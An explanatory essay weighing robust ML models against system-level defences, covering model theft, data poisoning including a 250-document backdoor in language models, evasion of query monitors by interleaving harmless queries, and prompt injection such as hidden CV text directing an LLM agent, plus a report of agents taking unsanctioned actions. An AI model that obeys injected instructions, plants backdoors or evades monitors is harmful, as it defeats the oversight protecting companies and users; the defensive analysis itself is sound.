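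Crude evasion is likely for a business like the shop, where strangers profit from a wrong decision, and the "realistic" rating is right. Attackers could also use the methods that robust models are trained to resist, but there is little evidence that they do so in practice.

### What missing reports can show

Suppose that victims recognise and report a share $d$ of all attacks. If each attack is independent, the probability that $n$ attacks produce no report at all is

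$$(1-d)^n$$

If victims notice half of all attacks, the chance that seven go entirely unreported is below 1%, so a lack of reports is good evidence that attacks are rare. If they notice only one in a hundred, even a hundred attacks have a 37% chance of producing no report. The lack of known gradient-based attacks is therefore weak evidence that they are rare unless we have some idea of the detection rate $d$, which may be very low for attacks designed to look normal.

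*A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) uses data that avoids part of this problem. It studies phishing messages that passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and were discovered only because recipients reported them. Messages that also fooled the recipients would be missing from the data.

The shop is in a better position than most, because cardholders usually dispute charges they didn't make. These disputes eventually show the shop which orders were fraudulent, though not whether the thief designed them to fool the model. The shop can also have reviewers check a random sample of orders. If they can recognise attacks and find none in 300 orders, the shop can be about 95% confident that $p$ is below 1%. To be equally confident that $p$ is below 0.1%, which matters if each attack is very expensive, it would need to find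 none in about 3,000.

### Whether stealing a model is harder than building one

Raff and colleagues doubt that model theft makes sense. They argue that stealing a model takes time and resources and produces a copy no better than the original, so the thief always stays behind the victim. They also point out that open-source developers reproduced much of the capability of OpenAI's GPT model within about a year.

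The paper's main test case is a commercial translation service. Researchers had sent it sentences, collected the translations and trained a model that matched its performance. Raff and colleagues object that this attack covered only one pair of languages. The service offers more than 100 languages, so a thief would have to repeat the attack over 5,000 times and find original sentences for each language. With that much work to do, the thief might as well build a translation system from scratch.

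This holds only for a thief who wants the whole product. A firm that translates German manuals into English needs only one language pair. Even copying the whole product may take far less work than they estimate. A hundred languages make 4,950 pairs, but a thief could copy just the 99 pairs that include English, a fiftieth of the work, and translate between any two other languages through English, with some loss of quality.

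AI developers now describe copying on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they wanted to improve their own models, particularly at coding, reasoning and using tools. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in making the accusation. If the accusation is broadly right, being able to build a model doesn't remove the reason to copy one, because a rival's answers are a cheap source of training data. The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so much of the traffic may have looked ordinary.

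Few firms have a model that competitors want this badly, so theft for commercial gain is probably unlikely for the average company. But a thief might also copy a fraud model to use as the substitute in a transfer attack. The researchers who evaded the email filter in ATLAS first trained a copy of it. The copy only has to behave like the original on the orders the thief wants to place. This kind of theft requires submitting inputs and seeing the results, and about 35% of the respondents to Grosse and colleagues let outsiders do both. Theft can therefore make evasion easier, which is missed when the two are rated separately.

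### Poisoning and shared models

The "unrealistic" rating for poisoning has the weakest support. Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation in which poisoning was often ineffective, but that evaluation was about people who alter their own photos to confuse facial recognition. Those people can't change a photo once someone has downloaded it, while the developer can wait for a better training method. A criminal who keeps adding new data to a model's training set can still change the attack.

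Raff, Benaroch and Farris also argue that an attacker who has to modify a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. Research once supported the premise that poisoning requires changing a lot of data. Grosse and colleagues compared 16 papers on poisoning with their survey of companies. Thirteen of the papers assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, but few of the companies drew that share of their data from public sources.

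Later work suggests that an attack can require much less poisoned data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet the attack needed no more malicious documents. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, and the study did not establish whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

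Poisoning a training set can also be cheap. NIST warns that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used to train models. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that \$60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two large image collections. These collections list web addresses instead of storing the images, so an attacker can buy expired domains and change what later users download.

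All of this shows that poisoning is possible, but not that it is common. An earlier survey by Grosse and colleagues recorded cases of poisoning in companies, although it relied on practitioners' own accounts.

The average firm's exposure depends largely on where its data comes from. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, 47% used no public sources, and the rating seems fair for them. But 17% took more than half of their data from public sources, where an attacker could reach it before the company collected it.

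The shop has a different weakness, because its customers create its training data. A fraud ring could plant a backdoor by using its own cards to place and pay for many orders that share an odd combination of details. The shop would correctly label these orders genuine, and the ring could later place orders with the same combination using stolen cards. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning and considers it a realistic threat where attackers can supply training examples but can't choose their labels. The attack makes sense only if the later fraud is worth more than the ring pays for the first orders.

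A company can also get a poisoned model from a supplier. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and list firms that supply models to others among those that should make robustness a priority. Raff's podcast remark about widely shared language models follows the same logic. An attacker might never target a regional shop, but could have good reason to poison a model that thousands of shops adapt. Nearly half of the surveyed practitioners build on third-party models, so the average firm can't judge its risk of poisoning only by asking who would want to attack it.

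## Whether protection around the model can replace robustness in it

Raff and colleagues propose five design mitigations for companies that face a real risk of attack. These can add friction for users and work for engineers, but the authors expect them to cost less than a robust model.

### Protecting the training data

A company can detect tampering with its training examples by signing them digitally. Software uses a secret key to compute a signature from each example and its label, and changing either one later makes the signature invalid. Suppose an intruder changed a label in the online shop's records from "fraudulent" to "genuine". Unless the intruder had also stolen the key, the shop would notice the change when it next checked the signatures and could restore the last clean version.

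Signing doesn't help if the data is already bad when it is signed. An attacker can alter an example before the company labels it, or get a job as a labeller and enter false labels. Raff and colleagues accept this but point out that both attacks are harder than editing stored records, especially if several people label each example. However, signing can't stop a fraud ring that plants a backdoor through real, paid-for orders, because the shop signs those orders too.

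Against attackers who try to extract customer records, the authors rely on differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single person's record has much effect on the result. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

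Here $\varepsilon$ measures privacy loss, not the size of an attack. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one customer's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.11.

Unusual records are the hardest to keep private. If the shop has only one customer in Greenland, the model's treatment of orders from Greenland may reveal what that person buys. Raff and colleagues suggest merging rare categories into "other" and rescaling numbers so that extreme values lie closer to the rest. This can make the model less useful, and could make it much less useful for fraud detection, where an odd destination or amount may be what reveals a thief.

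If the company adds the noise to each answer, the guarantee also weakens with every query. By the simplest accounting, 100 answers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ add up to $\varepsilon = 10$, which allows a factor of about 22,000. Adding the noise during training avoids this but requires retraining the model.

Differential privacy does less to prevent model theft. It hides individual records but preserves the general patterns that a thief copying the model wants. Raff, Benaroch and Farris say only that it can slow theft down, so their "solvable" rating is much better supported for personal data than for stolen models.

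They also suggest keeping the original data in an archive with no network connection and working with a copy that has secret, deliberate oddities added as watermarks. If a rival's model later reproduces the oddities, the company has evidence that the rival used its data. This might help in a lawsuit, but it doesn't prevent the theft, and the company first has to find the rival's model and be able to query it.

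### Restricting and auditing predictions

A company can reduce evasion by limiting who gets predictions, for example by requiring a credit card or an access key. It can add rules written by people, such as holding every large order to a new address, so that a thief has to get past both the rules and the model. It can also retrain the model regularly, because an attack built for the old version may fail against the new one.

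How well these protections work depends on the attacker. A credit-card requirement may deter someone who wants to probe a translation service anonymously, but the shop's thieves already use stolen cards. Quarterly retraining gives a thief up to three months to exploit a successful trick, and placing a fraudulent order takes minutes.

The fifth mitigation is to check a random sample of predictions by hand, which Raff and colleagues recommend to every company, whether or not it worries about attacks. The shop needs about 3,000 clean checks to be 95% confident that $p$ is below 0.1%, because at that rate the chance of finding no attacks is only

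$$(1-0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

If the reviewers recognise only half of all attacks, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how much a successful attack costs the shop. For the leading robust model on CIFAR-10, the break-even share is 0.8% if an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, and 0.08% if it costs a hundred times as much. With those figures, a clean audit of 3,000 orders would justify rejecting the robust model if an attack costs ten times as much, but the shop would need about 3,750 clean checks if it costs a hundred times as much.

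An audit measures attacks but doesn't stop them, and new kinds of attack can appear after the audit ends. Raff, Benaroch and Farris therefore also advise companies to look for customers who behave oddly. Their example is a user of a translation service who seems to live in France but requests many language pairs that don't include French.

### Six reasons for discounting an attack

Raff and colleagues applied these ideas to eight published cases. They count an attack as "real-world" only if it happened outside academia, to an organisation that didn't want it, and the attacker meant harm. They give six reasons why a reported attack may be less of a risk than it seems:

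- The attacker could achieve the same goal more easily in another way.
- The attack wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wants.
- Existing techniques outside machine learning can largely prevent it.
- It took place in a purely academic setting, with curated data and no full system around the model.
- Academics carried it out under realistic conditions, or even against a live product, but without malice, so it is unclear who would do it in practice.
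- Outsiders found the weakness and told the victim, who took action. A criminal would have had clear reasons to exploit it, but there may be no evidence that anyone did.

Not all of these are reassuring, because a preventable attack still succeeds against a company that hasn't taken the precautions, and criminals might have found a weakness before researchers did.

### The tax fraud and the antivirus bypass

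The costliest of the eight cases is a tax fraud in China, where a tax office used facial recognition to check who was submitting invoices. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, describe how two fraudsters began exploiting the system in 2018. They took high-definition photographs of other people and used a deepfake app to turn them into lifelike videos. A modified phone sent these videos to the recognition system in place of its camera feed. The fraudsters used the false identities to run a shell company that issued fake tax invoices, and obtained \$77 million.

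Raff and colleagues say that fingerprint checks would have made the fraud harder. Better still, the office could have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key to prove their identity. A fingerprint reader on the same phone might have been vulnerable to the same trick, but the key is a convincing solution. A robust model probably wouldn't have helped much, because the fraudsters submitted a complete, realistic face instead of a slightly altered image.

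Raff, Benaroch and Farris reach the opposite conclusion about Cylance, an antivirus product. It combined a machine learning detector with a whitelist, a list of features typical of safe programs, to avoid false alarms. Outsiders worked out the whitelist from the product and found that malware passed as harmless if it contained added text from the list. Researchers had described much the same attack on spam filters in 2005.

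Raff and colleagues concede that robust methods were among the few viable options for Cylance, which couldn't keep attackers away from a product it sold to home users. Cylance reportedly used such methods in its fix. They don't have to involve expensive adversarial training. Raff and colleagues cite malware detectors, including one Raff worked on, in which adding harmless content can't make a file look safer.

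Besides these two and the copied translation service, the authors discuss five cases, which the table summarises.

| Case | What happened | Reasons for discounting it | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition leak | A badly configured server exposed a company's training data and code | Outsiders reported it | Watermarked working data, an offline archive, answers limited to "match" or "no match", and robust methods |
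| Sticker on a hat | Researchers used a printed pattern to defeat face recognition | Easier alternatives, goal not achieved, academic setting | Vary the matching threshold, crop the image or have a person remove the sticker from it |
| Spam filter | Researchers copied a filter using scores it left in emails, then evaded it | Goal not achieved, outsiders reported it | None, because other parts of the filter still worked |
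| Search results | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results, which Microsoft denied | None | None, because Google kept its dominance |
| Voice login | Researchers played a sound that made a system accept the wrong speaker | Goal not achieved, ordinary defences exist, academic setting | Accept only registered phones |

Eight cases are too few to show how often design changes are enough, and Raff and colleagues selected them from the ATLAS catalogue and well-known papers. The tax fraud is the only case that clearly involved criminals who made money. Raff and colleagues suggested the remedies in hindsight and didn't test them. The sample probably contains no poisoning. The paper lists the hat and the facial recognition leak under poisoning, but a hat that fools a trained model is evasion, and the leak was an ordinary security failure.

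### Who still needs a robust model

In the eight cases, the authors found robust methods most useful where attackers had already stolen a model's details or could take the product apart on their own computers. They also say robustness should be a priority for governments and their suppliers, because hostile states can afford to try many kinds of attack at once. The same applies to banks and other targets that offer a large reward, and to suppliers of widely used models. For these organisations they recommend a three-part procedure:

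1. Assess the risk by listing the models in use, the plausible attacks on each and the circumstances in which they might occur.
2. Make the highest-risk models robust. A defence designed for the specific problem can be stronger and cheaper than a general one.
3. Reduce the risk outside the model. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from live Twitter messages without human approval. Reviewing its data and updates would have cost little compared with the scandal over its racist tweets.

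These organisations therefore need both robust models and design changes.

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, describe software that helps with the assessment. It uses the system owner's answers about the model and one type of attacker to rank possible attacks by feasibility, impact and published success rates. The researchers report that its results agreed closely with expert analysis across six applications. But many published success rates come from laboratory experiments, so the tool may rely on the unrealistic assumptions that Raff and colleagues criticize.

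### Monitoring queries

Eykholt and colleagues also want researchers to look beyond the model. They object that worst-case tests let attackers query a model freely without letting the defender respond. Attackers usually build an evasion attack by sending many nearly identical inputs, which a company could notice.

To test monitoring, Raff, Benaroch and Farris trained an ordinary and a robust image classifier on CIFAR-10. They attacked each one 100 times with a white-box method that follows the gradient, and 100 times with a black-box method that makes random changes and looks at the model's output. Without monitoring, every attack eventually succeeded. They then added a monitor that compared each new query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if it was too similar to any of them. To succeed, the attacker had to fool the model before the alarm went off.

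They tried three monitors, and each caught more than half of the attacks in every test. These are the numbers of attacks, out of 100, that got past the one they studied most closely, Blacklight:

| | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | 41 | 7 |
| Black-box attack | 24 | 13 |

Monitoring worked much better with the robust model, because attackers had to send more queries to fool it, which gave the monitor more chances to catch them. With the ordinary model, about a quarter of black-box attacks still succeeded. This suggests that monitoring can reduce the need for robustness but not fully replace it. The white-box results are somewhat artificial, since an attacker with a full copy of the model could prepare the attack offline and never trigger the alarm.

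Attackers did better when they sent harmless images between their attack queries. With gaps of 7, 15 and 35 harmless rounds, white-box successes against the robust model rose from 7 to 14, 20 and 25. Black-box successes rose from 13 to 16, 19 and 23.

The text of the study reports a much higher success rate, "almost 100%", for gaps longer than 35 rounds, but the table stops at 35, so no printed count supports this. That rate is plausible for gaps of 50 or more, when the monitor no longer holds the previous attack query, but less so for gaps only slightly longer than 35. The black-box results for 35 rounds also add up to 90 trials instead of 100, with no explanation.

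Spacing out queries makes an attack more expensive. Without monitoring, the black-box attack on the robust model took about 15 rounds on average, so sending 50 harmless queries between rounds would add about 700 queries. An attacker could probably afford that on a cheap online service, but it would be much harder at the shop, where each query is an order that needs a payment card.

Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts, which forces the company to compare customers. Eykholt and colleagues found no false alarms when they ran Blacklight on 10,000 small photographs, 117,577 pictures of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands. The shop should expect some false alarms, because payment records contain far less detail and honest customers often place similar orders. Attackers can also use ordinary-looking queries to train a substitute model, then develop their attacks on it offline.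 Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't propose a solution.

### A weak model inside Gmail

Gmail checks attachments with several layers of protection, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* shows how one weak model can undermine them. Because scanning takes a lot of computation, a small model first identifies each file's type and helps send it to a specialised scanner. Google had published this model, so an attacker could study an exact copy.

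The researchers made the model misidentify 90% of files by changing 13 bytes, while keeping the files usable. With the Gmail team's permission, they then got a malicious PDF through the whole system to their own account. The surrounding protection made the attack harder, because they also had to avoid a separate rule that chose a scanner based on the file extension.

As a remedy, Google changed the model and now uses a private version that reads each file after it is lightly scrambled with a secret key. In tests, an attacker with a lot of computing power who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The researchers had also tried adversarial training but gave it up because it lowered accuracy on ordinary files, from 99% to 97% when they trained against changes of 10 bytes and to below 90% at 15 bytes.

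They also tested retraining the model from a different random start, which is similar to the regular retraining that Raff and colleagues recommend. This cut the success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes from 90% to 35%, but attackers who trained several substitute models recovered most of the difference.

The surrounding protections weren't enough in this case, and Google had to fix the model. But the results also support the authors' doubts about adversarial training, because a change that needed far fewer resources made attacks harder with little effect on accuracy. That change depends on keeping the key secret, and an attacker with full access to the system could still succeed. Gmail is also a high-value target, so it probably falls under the paper's exceptions.

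### Hostile instructions to language-model agents

Official guidance on AI agents, language models that can take actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds, now relies heavily on system design. The main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. A job applicant might use invisible text in a CV to tell the model to approve them for an interview.

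In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that prompt injection may never be completely preventable. A database can keep instructions separate from data, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no such boundary. The article therefore recommends limiting the damage by using ordinary software outside the model to restrict its actions, and by giving a model that reads a stranger's email no more privileges than the stranger has.

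If the shop used an agent to answer customers, it could let the agent propose refunds but require a person to approve them. A hidden instruction might then produce a suspicious request instead of a payment. This safeguard is harder to apply to the shop's fraud model, because the model's whole job is to approve orders, and having a person check every approval would remove the reason for using it.

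David C gives much the same advice as Raff and colleagues, but for a different reason. They recommend design changes mainly because robust models cost most companies too much, while he doubts anyone can make a language model fully resistant to injection. He still supports techniques that make injection harder, such as marking outside content as data, and says a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

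Design changes may also protect against several kinds of attack at once. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, mapped possible attacks on a healthcare assistant. They found that ordinary hacking, adversarial attacks and prompt injection often pass through the same few points, where one control can block several routes. This result comes from difficulty scores they assigned to each attack step, not from real attacks.

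Later guidance still emphasizes limiting damage. In August 2026, after several incidents of AI models taking unsanctioned or unintended actions, the NCSC issued interim advice. It urged companies to run agents in closed-off environments, with human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, likewise recommends giving agents as little access as possible and isolating them from other systems. But it also advises developers to train agents on adversarial examples and to filter out injected instructions, so it doesn't treat system design as a complete substitute for a robust model. The agencies say that even with these measures, organisations should use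 agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.
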